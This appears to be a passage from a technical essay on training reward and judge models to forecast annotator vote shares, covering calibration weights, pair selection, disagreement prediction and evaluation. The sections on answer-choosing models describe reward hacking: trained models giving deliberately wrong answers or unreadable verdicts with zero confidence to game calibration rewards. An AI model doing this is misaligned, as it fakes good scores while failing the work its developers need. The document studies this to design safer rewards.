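The distortion is smaller with small panels. If three annotators judge each pair and p* is 0.7, the majority prefers A on only 78% of such pairs. For a model that learns from many similar pairs, the best forecast at λ = 5 is then 0.71 instead of 0.75. The developer could also undo the distortion after training. For a large panel and a log term, p* = [(1 + λ)q − 1]/λ for the response the majority prefers, so a forecast of 0.75 at λ = 5 converts back to 0.7. This only works if training has reached the optimum.

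Dropping the majority term is simpler. A model that optimizes a proper score on the votes already ranks the responses correctly, since p* is above one half whenever most of the population prefers A. Keeping the term might still help a limited model rank pairs. Zhang and colleagues' Bradley-Terry models matched slightly more votes on MultiPref after training on majority verdicts, but with 500 test pairs the difference could easily be noise.

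### When the model chooses the answer

Some models answer a question and also output the probability that the answer is right. For these models, setting λ too high can do more harm than poor calibration, because a model can make its confidence accurate by giving predictably wrong answers and reporting low confidence in them.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a reward for such models, which they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of its stated confidence. Let p be the chance that its answer is right, and give the Brier term a weight of λ. A model that honestly reports p has an expected reward of:

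p − λp(1 − p)

The slope of this expression is 1 − λ + 2λp. If λ is at most 1, the slope is never negative for any p between 0 and 1, so a better answer always earns more. If λ is greater than 1, the slope is negative near p = 0, and the model can gain by making a poor answer worse. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, always earns exactly 0:

| Chance of being right | Brier term, λ = 1 | Brier term, λ = 2 | Log term, λ = 1 |
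|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With a Brier weight of 2, a deliberate error scores higher than any honest answer that is less than 50% likely to be right. With a log weight of 1, that threshold rises to about 65%.

Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough reward for correctness removes this incentive for any bounded proper score, but that no finite reward does so for the log score. Tan and colleagues derive a simple test for a wider class of rewards. Given a proper score, a right answer stated with almost no confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong answer stated with the same confidence. For the Brier term, these rewards are 1 − λ and 0, so λ can again be at most 1. For the log term, the reward for the right answer falls without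 limit as the confidence approaches 0.

With clipping, the log term passes the test if λ is small enough. If confidence is clipped to a minimum of ε, λ can be at most 1/log((1 − ε)/ε). Li and colleagues used an ε of 0.001 for judge models, which limits λ to about 0.14, far below the weight of 1 that a developer might try first.

### Whether models find the exploit

Damani and colleagues tested whether a model would learn to give an answer that was certain to be wrong and state zero confidence in it. In each task, one of five options was drawn according to hidden probabilities. The model saw up to five past draws, predicted the next one and stated its confidence. The prompt also allowed it to answer −1 with a confidence of 0 if it was really unsure, although −1 never matched a draw. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 10,000 of these tasks. With the Brier term, the model predicted 34.4% of draws correctly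 and had an ECE of 0.02. With the log term, it answered −1 nearly every time, so its accuracy was 0 even though its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect 0.00.

The experiment shows that training can find the exploit when the prompt makes it easy to find, as this one did. The same researchers saw no collapse on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy was 63.0% with the correctness reward alone, 62.1% with the Brier term added and 59.5% with the log term added. ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.03 with the Brier term and 0.07 with the log term. The Brier term greatly improved calibration and lowered accuracy by about one point, while the log term did slightly worse on both.

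Tan and colleagues tested more rewards on more datasets. Their names for them are easy to misread. "Brier Score" and "Log Loss" are calibration terms alone, with no reward for being right. "Brier-2" adds a Brier term with a weight of 2 to the correctness reward, and "Log-1" adds a log term with a weight of 1. The "Brier-log Hybrid" isn't a sum of the two scores but a separate proper score, which pays c for a right answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. These are the accuracies of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters:

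| Reward | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Brier term only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log term only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + Brier, λ = 1 | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Correctness + Brier, λ = 2 | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness + log, λ = 1 | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
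| Correctness + log, λ = 0.19 | 42.6% | 62.7% | 20.9% | 65.4% |
| Brier-log Hybrid | 29.2% | 61.1% | 19.2% | 64.4% |

DeepMath contains difficult mathematics problems, and HotpotQA-Modified randomly omits two of the source paragraphs, which makes some questions much harder. On the modified questions, the Brier term with λ = 2 reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy items and by more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if the model gave up on the questions it was least likely to get right. Testing only on HotpotQA would not have revealed the problem.

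The theory predicts where a model has an incentive to give up, but not whether it will learn to do so. On the hard problems in BigMath, another mathematics dataset, the correctness reward alone gave 32% accuracy, which is well inside the range where both exploitable rewards favor giving up. Yet accuracy was 27% with the log term at λ = 1 and 32% with the Brier term at λ = 2. Tan and colleagues leave it to future work to determine when the exploit appears.

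Removing the incentive to make deliberate errors doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. An honest attempt always earns more than a deliberate error under the Brier-log Hybrid, but accuracy on hard DeepMath problems still fell by nearly 13 points, possibly because the reward for trying is tiny on difficult problems. An honest answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.005, half what it earns with the Brier term at λ = 1.

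### Raising the weight during training

A developer can also start with a small λ and increase it once the model gets more answers right. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, raising λ from 0.8 to 1.2 along an S-shaped curve. They measured confidence by sampling eight answers to each question and checking how many had the same meaning, rather than by asking the model for a number. A right answer received a calibration reward equal to the share of the other answers that agreed with it, and a wrong answer received the share that disagreed.

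Suppose a fraction a of the sampled answers are right and identical, while the wrong answers all differ from one another. A right answer then earns a reward of about 1 + λa, and a wrong one earns λ. If λ is at most 1, the right answer always earns more. At λ = 1.2, it earns more only if more than one in six answers are right. Starting with λ below 1 therefore keeps wrong answers from earning more than right ones while right answers are still scarce.

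The calibration reward had to be combined with the correctness reward. When Yu and colleagues used the calibration reward alone, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HotpotQA fell from 19% to about 3% within 2,000 training examples. Accuracy rose to 27% with both rewards and to 31% with the correctness reward alone. The shape of the schedule mattered much less. On a Qwen model, ECE ended at 0.115 with the S-shaped curve, 0.118 with a constant weight and 0.125 with a linear increase. A developer therefore has little reason to tune the schedule before tuning λ.

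This agreement reward wouldn't teach a model p*. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A, and an answer counts as right when it matches a random annotator's vote. If a fraction a of the samples favours A, an answer's expected calibration reward is 0.7a + 0.3(1 − a), or 0.3 + 0.4a, which is highest when every sample favours A. The reward suits questions with one right answer, where the goal is full agreement on that answer.

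### Why a judge of a fixed pair escapes

A judge model that receives two responses and reports only a probability can't improve its score by getting something wrong on purpose. Its expected Brier penalty is λ[(q − p*)² + p*(1 − p*)], where q is the probability it reports and p* depends on the annotators' view of the pair, which the judge can't change. A model that answers questions, however, can reduce the corresponding p(1 − p) term to zero by choosing an answer that is sure to be wrong.

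In an experiment close to this comparison, Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for accuracy and continued training it with the Brier term alone. When the updates covered everything the model wrote, its accuracy fell to 0 because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. When the updates covered only the analysis and confidence after the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08. In the second case, training treated the answer as given, as a judge's training treats the pair.

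A judge that states a verdict and then its confidence in that verdict has slightly more ways to exploit the reward. If p* is 0.55, it still does better to name the more popular response than the less popular one, because both verdicts have the same expected calibration penalty and the correctness reward favours the more popular one. But the judge might instead write an unreadable verdict with a confidence of 0. If that counts as wrong, it earns 0, while the honest verdict earns 0.55 − 0.69 = −0.14 on average under a log term with λ = 1. The judge would then learn to write unreadable verdicts on contested pairs in particular. Developers can prevent this by giving unreadable output the lowest possible reward, as Li and colleagues did.

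An ordinary reward model doesn't have this option, because it always scores every response. A badly chosen λ can instead give it the wrong confidence on contested pairs, as in the necklace example.

### Sampling pairs by content

A developer who combines datasets may be setting λ without realising it. Suppose the training data contain one majority verdict for every five individual votes on similar pairs. If the panels are large and p* is 0.7, a prediction of 0.75 gives the lowest log score, as it does with λ = 5. If verdicts and votes are equally common, the best prediction is 0.85. Adding a large public dataset that records only winners can therefore undo much of the benefit of collecting individual votes.

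If every pair has the same kind of label, the developer can sample pairs by their content without changing the best forecast for any of them. Showing the model gift questions ten times as often multiplies their contribution to the expected loss by ten, but the loss on the necklace pair is still lowest at a forecast of 0.7. Sampling this way is useful when a model has too little capacity or training time to fit everything, because the developer can make it fit gift questions better, though it will fit other topics worse.

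This guarantee holds only if the model can distinguish the sampled pairs from the others. Suppose half of gift questions have a p* of 0.6 and half have 0.8, but the model gives them all the same forecast. Its best forecast is 0.7, but this falls to 0.65 if the developer trains it on three questions of the first kind for every one of the second.

### Selecting pairs by their votes

Selecting pairs by their votes changes the target even for a model with unlimited capacity. Many developers prefer pairs on which annotators agreed because they expect cleaner labels. With three votes per pair and a p* of 0.7, all three annotators choose A on 34.3% of pairs and all three choose B on 2.7%. The unanimous pairs make up 37% of the total, and A wins 0.343/0.37, or 93%, of them. A model trained only on these pairs learns to forecast 0.93 instead of 0.7.

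The distortion has a neat form in a Bradley-Terry model. Keeping only pairs with m unanimous votes multiplies the log odds of the target by m, so it multiplies the correct margin by m too:

| Votes per pair | Share of pairs kept | Target when p* = 0.7 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 58% | 0.84 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 37% | 0.93 | 2.54 |
| 5 | 17% | 0.99 | 4.24 |

Stricter filtering makes overconfidence worse. A developer who pays for five votes per pair and keeps only the unanimous pairs gets a more overconfident model than one who pays for one vote per pair and keeps all the pairs.

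Favouring disputed pairs creates the opposite bias. If the developer trains on every pair with a two-to-one vote twice and every unanimous pair once, the average soft label for p* = 0.7 falls to 0.65. If she keeps only the two-to-one pairs, it falls to 0.57. She might do this to train the model more on contested items and end up with one that exaggerates disagreement.

HelpSteer2's standard release, for example, leaves out pairs with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues note that the excluded annotations are in a separate folder, so a developer who wants to predict p* can add them back. A model trained without them will tend to learn that people agree more than they do. A test set with the same exclusions won't reveal the problem, because a forecast of 0.93 looks well calibrated on pairs that were included only if annotators were unanimous.

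If the developer still wants to select pairs by their votes, she can correct for this in two ways. First, she can divide each pair's loss by the rate at which she sampled it. A two-to-one pair that appears twice as often then counts half as much each time, and the target returns to 0.7. This can't recover pairs she has thrown out. Second, she can split each pair's votes into two groups, use one to decide how often to show the pair, and train on the other. The training votes played no part in the selection, so their expected share is still p*.

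### Choosing a value for λ

No formula gives the best λ for a real model, so the developer has to try several values. For an ordinary reward model or a judge of fixed pairs, a reasonable sweep is 0, 1, 2, 5 and 20, plus a run with the calibration term alone. If the model also chooses the answer it rates, the sweep should stop at 1 for the Brier term. For the log term, it should stop at a much lower limit, which is set by clipping. Each value needs more than one run, because Turtel and colleagues' repeated runs showed that a small gain may come from the random seed.

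The validation pairs should have about ten votes each and include pairs on which annotators disagreed. The developer then reports accuracy and the Brier score separately for contested and uncontested pairs, because one overall figure can hide a difference between the two groups. Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 to predict averaged helpfulness ratings from 1 to 5. Its predicted ratings for the two responses differed by 0.68 points on average over all test pairs. The gap was no smaller on the most contested pairs, where annotators had significantly preferred opposite responses (0.83), than on pairs where they agreed on a winner (0.81).

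The developer should not use the same votes to sort pairs into the two groups and to score the forecasts. Suppose a model correctly forecasts 0.7 for A on a set of pairs with three votes each. A gets 93% of the votes among the unanimous pairs, so the model looks underconfident there, and 57% among the others, where it looks overconfident. With ten votes per pair, the developer can use five to classify the pair and the other five to score it. Some pairs will land in the wrong group, but the error won't favour one value of λ over another.

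Accuracy on uncontested pairs shows whether the calibration term is interfering with the reward model's main task of ranking responses. Among the values of λ that keep this accuracy within noise of the best, the developer should choose the one with the lowest Brier score on contested pairs. The differences in Brier score may be small. On the necklace pair with a log term, moving from λ = 0 to λ = 1 would lower the expected score from 0.30 to 0.2325 if the model reached each optimum. Moving to λ = 5 would lower it to 0.2125, and no value can bring it below 0.21. If the run with the calibration term alone is just as accurate as the others, she can leave out the majority verdicts and doesn't need to choose λ.

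## Predicting which items are contested without knowing why

A low Brier score on contested pairs shows that a reward model's forecasts are close to the vote shares, but it doesn't show how the model arrives at them. A proper scoring rule depends only on the forecast and the votes, so a model that forecasts 0.7 for the necklace pair because the question is about a gift gets the same score as one that forecasts 0.7 because the responses differ in length. The topic is a surface cue here, a feature that correlates with disagreement in the training data but isn't what people disagree about.

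### What the Brier score measures

Suppose half of the pairs in a dataset are about politics. Annotators split evenly on half of the political pairs. On all the remaining pairs, political or not, 90% prefer the same response. For simplicity, let p* be the share of annotators who prefer the more popular response, and assume the model can always tell which response that is. The average p* is then 0.8.

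The expected Brier score has three parts:

expected Brier score = calibration error + (variance of p* − resolution) + average of p*(1 − p*)

The calibration error is the average squared gap between each forecast and the share of votes among all pairs with that forecast. Resolution is the variance of those shares, so it is high if the forecasts separate pairs that people agree on from pairs they disagree on. It can't exceed the variance of p*, which is 0.03 in this dataset. The last term, the irreducible spread due to annotator disagreement, is 0.13 here.

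| What the model recognises | Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 for every pair | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| The topic | 0.7 for politics, 0.9 otherwise | 0 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Which pairs divide people | 0.5 or 0.9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

All three models are perfectly calibrated. The topic-only model forecasts 0.7 for political pairs, and 70% of the votes on those pairs go to the more popular response. But 0.7 is wrong for each individual pair, because people split either evenly or nine to one.

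The topic-only model would also appear to detect contested pairs well. It ranks every contested pair above the two thirds of uncontested pairs that aren't political, and gives it the same score as the remaining third. This produces an AUROC of 0.83, far above the 0.615 that Zhang and colleagues' best model reached on MultiPref, although the topic-only model can't distinguish one political pair from another.

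A model that identifies which pairs divide people still gets a better Brier score, so enough data and training should improve on predictions made from the topic alone. But the remaining gain is only 0.02, which may be too small to learn from noisy votes, as it may have been on MultiPref.

### When the cue fits the training data perfectly

More data won't help if the cue and the disagreement always occur together. Suppose the developer collected the political pairs from a debating forum, where people split evenly on all of them, and 90% still agree on everything else. A model that recognises only the topic forecasts 0.5 for politics and 0.9 otherwise, and so does a model that recognises what divides people. Both have an expected Brier score of 0.17, with no calibration error and the highest possible resolution. Changing the scoring rule, the calibration weight or the number of votes per pair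 can't distinguish the two models, and neither can a test set from the same forum.

The difference appears when users start asking political questions with settled answers, such as how many seats a parliament has. If half of the political pairs are now like this, the data match the first example. The model that detects what divides people adjusts its forecasts and scores 0.13. The topic-only model still forecasts 0.5 for every political pair and scores 0.17, which is worse than forecasting 0.8 for everything. It is overconfident on a new subject that divides people as evenly as the forum's debates did. It forecasts 0.9 for those pairs, so its expected Brier score on each is 0.16 above the lowest possible.

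### Predicting disagreement directly

A developer who mainly wants to find contested items can train a model to predict the amount of disagreement directly, without predicting the vote share. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) compared this approach with the more obvious method, which is to predict the distribution of labels and calculate the disagreement from it. Their main measure of disagreement was the chance that two randomly chosen doctors would give a patient different grades.

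They prove that when the model has less information than the doctors, the direct method is right on average and the indirect method overestimates disagreement. For the political pairs in the first example, a topic-only model forecasts a 70% vote share, which implies that two annotators disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). But they disagree 50% of the time on the evenly split pairs and 18% on the others, an average of 34%. A model trained directly on disagreement would learn the correct average, but it would predict 34% for every political pair because it lacks the information to tell which ones are evenly split.

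Another of their examples shows that a model can predict disagreement exactly without being able to predict the answer. Each case is a number drawn from one of two bell curves, centred at −1 and 1, and the experts say which curve it came from. The experts see the number, but the model gets only its absolute value. When the number is far from zero, the experts are nearly certain. The model can't tell which curve they will choose, so the indirect method forecasts 50/50 and predicts the same high disagreement for every case. The direct method can learn that the experts agree when the number is far from zero.

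The main experiment used photographs of the retina that doctors had graded from 1 to 5 for an eye disease caused by diabetes. Doctors often also have the patient's history, which the model did not see. The direct method identified images with high disagreement with an AUROC of 78.1%, compared with 76.6% for the stronger of two indirect models. On a separate set of images, the researchers ranked cases by how far the individual grades were from a consensus that three doctors had reached through discussion. The direct models' rankings were about as accurate as one based on five doctors' grades, and the indirect models' rankings matched one based on four doctors' grades.

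The gap was larger in a test on blurred pictures of house numbers, at 88.0% against 75.8%. The researchers had made the labels noisier for blurrier pictures, so a model could predict disagreement by detecting blur, even if it couldn't read the number. This is fine when blur causes the disagreement, but a model trained to predict disagreement would learn to detect blur just as readily if the two only happened to occur together.

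### How well text predicts disagreement

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, tested how far the wording of a comment predicts the variance of people's ratings of it. They used three datasets in which people had rated online comments for offensiveness, hate or toxicity. A fixed language model turned each comment into a list of numbers, and a small network learned to predict either the variance itself or the whole distribution of ratings. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and observed variance, averaged over five random splits of the data:

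| Dataset | Comments | Ratings per comment | Points on the scale | Predicting variance | Best model predicting the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 35,800 | about 4 | 3 | 0.389 | 0.393 |
| Hate speech | 5,990 | about 11 | 3 | 0.424 | 0.454 |
| Toxicity | 106,000 | about 5 | 5 | 0.308 | 0.307 |

The correlations are moderate. Predicting the variance directly ranked the comments no better than predicting the distribution, but it had the lowest squared error, or tied for it, on all three datasets. This fits Raghu and colleagues' proof, which concerns the average level of predicted disagreement and not how items rank by it.

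The researchers also measured how well the models detected any disagreement, using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of contested items found. The models scored about 0.92 on the toxicity data, but around 85% of those comments had some disagreement, so a model that always predicted disagreement would score about the same.

Variance doesn't show whether people hold opposite views, so Zhang and Çöltekin proposed an opposition index:

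index = 2 × (the smaller of P_low and P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of ratings at the low end, in the middle and at the high end of the scale. The index is 0 if either end gets no ratings, and 1 if half of the annotators choose each end. One comment with an index of 1 was a joke that Donald Trump would enjoy April Fools' Day because fake news is acceptable then. Three annotators rated it offensive and three rated it inoffensive.

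For comments with an observed index near 1, the models predicted an index of only about 0.4. The researchers suggest that such comments were rare in training, that careless ratings inflated some of the observed values, and that the annotators' ideology or experience caused disagreement that can't be predicted from the text.

Part of the gap may also come from selecting comments based on only a few ratings each. If 80% of people choose the low end and 20% the high end, the true index is 0.4. Four annotators will still split evenly on such a comment 15% of the time, which gives an observed index of 1. A prediction of 0.4 would still be correct. This explanation is weaker for the hate speech data, which has about 11 ratings per comment. The study also used a single small text encoder, so a larger model might find more signal in the same comments.

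### Whether reasoning helps

Larger language models might do better by reasoning about who would object to a text and why. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this on hate speech, three kinds of emotion and HelpSteer2's preference data. They gave language models with 8 to 671 billion parameters the original annotation guidelines and asked what share of people would give each label. They compared ordinary chat models, with and without an instruction to reason first, to the DeepSeek-R1 series, which had learned to write long reasoning through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

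The researchers also fine-tuned two much smaller models, ModernBERT and DeBERTa, on thousands of items with several human labels each, using the Brier score on soft labels. The table gives the correlation between human disagreement, p(1 − p), and the same quantity calculated from each forecast, on 1,000 random items per dataset. For the prompted models, it shows the best result among the five sizes, without examples in the prompt:

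| Model | HelpSteer2 | Hate speech | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Ambiguous emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 0.003 | 0.426 | 0.277 | 0.487 | 0.249 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.020 | 0.554 | 0.336 | 0.530 | 0.289 |
| Chat model, no reasoning | 0.183 | 0.461 | 0.241 | 0.444 | 0.126 |
| Chat model, reasoning first | 0.230 | 0.399 | 0.233 | 0.389 | 0.183 |
| DeepSeek-R1 series | 0.188 | 0.426 | 0.274 | 0.419 | 0.147 |

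The HelpSteer2 column is the most relevant to reward models. Models fine-tuned on human vote shares with a proper score learned almost nothing about which pairs were contested, as Zhang and colleagues had found for Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref. The best prompted model did better, but its correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in disagreement.

The higher correlations on hate speech may be weak evidence that models have learned what divides people. If most posts are plainly harmless, any post with a hostile word in it is more contested than the typical post, so a model can get a good correlation just by detecting possible hostility. This shortcut doesn't work for preference pairs, because the less popular response isn't rare or easy to recognise.

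Ni and colleagues also selected 200 items per dataset on which at least two annotators, making up at least a third of the total, disagreed with the majority. On the HelpSteer2 pairs in this set, the fine-tuned models' forecasts were closest to the vote shares, with average errors of 0.094 and 0.109. The chat models that reasoned first had an average error of 0.202. But when five annotators split three to two, a forecast of 0.5 is off by only 0.1. A model that forecast 0.5 for every pair would therefore do about as well as the fine-tuned models, which had no useful information about which pairs were contested.

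Reasoning before forecasting helped the chat models. In 50 matched comparisons, it raised their correlation with human disagreement 64% of the time and brought their forecasts closer to the vote shares on contested items 70% of the time. The DeepSeek-R1 models beat the chat models on those items in only 18% of comparisons, and forcing them to reason for longer rarely made a significant difference.

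To find out why, the researchers read 40 cases in which the largest reasoning model and the largest chat model disagreed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model wrote as if everyone would apply the guideline the same way, while the chat model discussed people with different backgrounds. This is some evidence that the chat model looked for reasons people might disagree, but a model's written reasoning may not determine its forecast. These models are also well over a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

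### Evidence on surface cues

Neither study altered the texts to find out which features the forecasts depended on, and no published study seems to have demonstrated this failure directly in a reward model trained on votes. The case for it is an inference from the training objective, which can't penalise a cue that always gives the right forecast, and from related tasks, where models often rely on features that only happen to predict the training labels, a problem known as shortcut learning.

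The closest evidence comes from Reddit, where members of separate discussion communities vote posts up or down. Hessel and Lee (2019), in *Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features*, studied about 15,000 posts from six communities, comparing those that split the votes with those that nearly everyone had voted up. In the personal finance community, the phrase "my parents" was more common in controversial posts, such as those about living with one's parents. In the relationships community, it was more common in uncontroversial posts, such as those about a parental divorce. A model that learned from the personal finance posts to treat the phrase as a sign of controversy would be wrong in the relationships community.

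They also trained classifiers on one community and tested them on another. The text of early comments predicted controversy best within a community, but the speed and branching pattern of the replies transferred better between communities, plausibly because the pattern of replies reflects an argument already under way, while the words mostly reflect its subject. A reward model has no replies to learn from because it scores a response before anyone has reacted.

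Other researchers who study controversy detection expect the same weakness. *Integrating Semantic and Structural Information with Graph Convolutional Network for Controversy Detection* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2020) argues that topic-related features help on familiar topics and can hurt on unfamiliar ones. In a dispute over whether one phone company had imitated another's cartoon avatars, the words "copy" and "similar" signaled controversy, but they would be of little use in a dispute about something else. *Improved and Robust Controversy Detection in General Web Pages Using Semantic Approaches* (Linmans, 2018) tested classifiers on different periods and unseen topics because controversies change over time.

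Simple cues predict annotator disagreement to some extent. In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026), a decision tree predicted how much annotators agreed about the emotion in a line of dialogue, using features such as punctuation, emotional words and whether the speaker's intent was clear. Its accuracy ranged from 58% to 84% across four datasets. Unclear intent is a plausible reason for people to disagree, but punctuation probably isn't. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that, of the text features it examined, only length was significantly associated with disagreement among human coders, who disagreed more about longer texts. One explanation it offers is that ambiguity depends on how a passage relates to the coding rules, which general features of the text can't capture.

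Surface cues are hard to list in advance because a feature such as length can cause disagreement in one pair and be only a cue to it in another. In the necklace pair, people disagree about length itself. In a pair where a long answer contains a subtle error, they may disagree because some of them missed the error, which is easier to do in a long answer.

Some causes of disagreement aren't in the text. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) criticises an earlier classification of disagreement for treating the annotator's identity as a property of the item, for example by attributing disagreement to personal bias because the text belongs to a divisive topic. A reward model trained on anonymous votes has to do something similar. If supporters of two parties judge a response differently, the model has no data on who supports which party and can only learn which kinds of text tend to split the votes.

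### When a prediction without reasons is enough

For some purposes, such as deciding which items should get more votes, a developer doesn't need to know why people disagree. Estimating the vote share with the same standard error takes nearly three times as many votes when p* is 0.5 as when it is 0.9. In the first political example, a developer using a topic-only model would collect extra votes on all the political pairs. Half of those votes would go to uncontested pairs, but every contested pair would get some. Mistakes also do little harm, because the new votes show whether people disagree.

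Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Venire*, built a system of this kind for Reddit moderators, who often decide alone whether to remove a comment. It predicts how each moderator would decide and recommends a panel when they are likely to disagree. The researchers first tested the approach on the same toxicity ratings that Zhang and Çöltekin used. Without information about who had rated a comment, the model was 70% accurate at identifying three-to-two splits. Always predicting agreement would have done as well, since only 30% of comments had such a split. However, the model's AUROC of 0.69 shows that it ranked comments better than chance. Adding the raters' identities raised the AUROC to 0.74, so some of the disagreement depended on who was judging.

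On a smaller dataset, where 34 people applied a real community's rule against rudeness, a model without rater information predicted disagreement with 62% accuracy. Human raters who tried to predict disagreement on the same comments did equally well. A developer may therefore lose little accuracy by using a model instead of a person.

The best way to assign extra votes depends on the goal. In Koshy and colleagues' simulations, sending the comments with the highest predicted disagreement to panels uncovered more dissent than choosing comments at random. It didn't bring decisions closer to the majority view, because a small panel on an evenly split comment is almost as likely to side with the minority. Convening a panel only when the first rater differed from the predicted majority worked much better for that purpose. On the toxicity data, it gave nearly the full benefit of universal panels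 while sending only about a third of the comments to one. A reward model developer who wants to measure p* needs to find dissent, so selecting by predicted disagreement suits her better than it suited the moderators. She should still reserve some extra votes for randomly chosen pairs, because contested pairs without the familiar cue would otherwise never get any.

### When it is not enough

New topics are the clearest problem, because a cue that predicted disagreement on old topics may mislead on new ones, and there are no votes to correct it. The developer may not notice until users complain that the system treats a factual question as a matter of opinion, or the reverse. The risk is greater when the developer trains a policy on the forecasts, because the policy can learn to change the cue without changing what people think of the response.

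A forecast based on a cue also can't show why annotators disagree. If a model forecasts 0.7 for the necklace pair, the developer might want to know whether to revise the annotation guidelines, ask users how much detail they want, or correct an error that some annotators missed. The right step depends on the cause of the disagreement, but the forecast is the same for each cause.

The same gap matters when the developer wants a response that respects both sides. For the necklace question, the policy could give a short answer and offer more detail. A model that detects the dispute over length could predict that this response would satisfy most of the people who had disagreed, but one that relies on the topic would predict the same split as before, because the question is still about a gift.

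## Testing what the disagreement prediction rests on

People often evaluate a finished reward model by first checking its expected calibration error (ECE), but on contested pairs ECE can be lower for the worse model. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first response in each of a hundred pairs, and the panels are so large that the majority always picks it. Measured against those majority verdicts, a model that always predicts 0.7 has an ECE of 0.3, while one that always predicts 0.99 has an ECE of 0.01.

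### Comparing forecasts with votes, item by item

Baan and colleagues propose three measures that compare the forecast for each item with the votes on that item. The strictest is the distance between the two distributions, which for a pair of responses is |q − s|, where q is the forecast and s the observed vote share. The second is the entropy of the forecast minus the entropy of the votes, which compares how evenly the two are spread across the possible answers. The third is the share of items on which the forecast ranks the answers in the same order as the votes, which for two responses equals accuracy. A forecast of 0.3 on a pair with a vote share of 0.7 has no entropy error, but it is 0.4 away from the votes and favours the wrong response.

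Item-level errors also show where a correction helps and where it harms. When Baan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to their classifier, it made fewer very large errors but also matched the votes almost exactly on fewer items. For a realistic benchmark, they drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and used those shares as forecasts. Two such samples had nearly identical error distributions, with a KL divergence of 0.004. The classifier's error distribution was much further from the samples', with a divergence of 0.688 before temperature scaling and 0.611 after it.

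The absolute distance needs many votes, however. If p* is 0.7 and each pair has five votes, the forecast with the smallest expected distance is 0.8, because that is the median vote share. The squared distance doesn't have this fault, and a developer can subtract the part that comes from having only m votes:

estimated squared error = (q − s)² − s(1 − s)/(m − 1)

The result can be negative for a single pair, but its average over many pairs is an unbiased estimate of the average (q − p*)².

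Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2024), in *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations*, suggest a cheaper substitute for large panels. They asked two or three people for a number, such as how likely a statement is to be true, and compared it with a number calculated from the model's forecast. On items from ChaosNLI, this ranked five models almost exactly as 100 votes per item did. But a middling number could come from two people who are both unsure or from averaging two firm, opposite views, so the method is poorly suited to measuring whether people are divided.

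Even when its item-level score is perfect, a forecast may depend on a surface cue rather than on the dispute itself. The four tests below are meant to distinguish the two.

### Comparing the model with topic and length alone

The easiest test to run needs only a set of pairs with about ten votes each. The developer trains a small model, such as a decision tree, to predict disagreement from the prompt's topic and the lengths of the two responses. She then groups test pairs that have the same topic and similar lengths. Within each group, she measures how often the reward model's forecast is closer to 50/50 for a contested pair than for an uncontested one. The small model scores 0.5 on this measure because it doesn't distinguish between pairs in the same group.

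A reward model passes with a score of 0.62 and fails with 0.51. With 200 contested and 200 uncontested pairs, the standard error is at least 0.03. Grouping the pairs matters because a model can get a high overall score just by recognizing the topic. The topic-only model in the earlier political example had an AUROC of 0.83 over all pairs, but it would score 0.5 among the political ones.

Length belongs in the baseline because it can predict disagreement among human coders. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* tested six text features, and only length was significantly linked to that disagreement. The regression allowed each source paper its own level of disagreement, so differences in subject or coding rules between papers couldn't produce the result. Length had no significant link to disagreement among language models, so a developer whose test votes come from a language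 model might miss a reward model's dependence on length.

A failure here isn't conclusive, because verbosity was a cause of disagreement in about four in ten of the contested pairs that Zhang and colleagues read, and a model should use length on those pairs. The developer has to change the text to find out whether the model uses length for the right reason.

### Editing the cue and the cause separately

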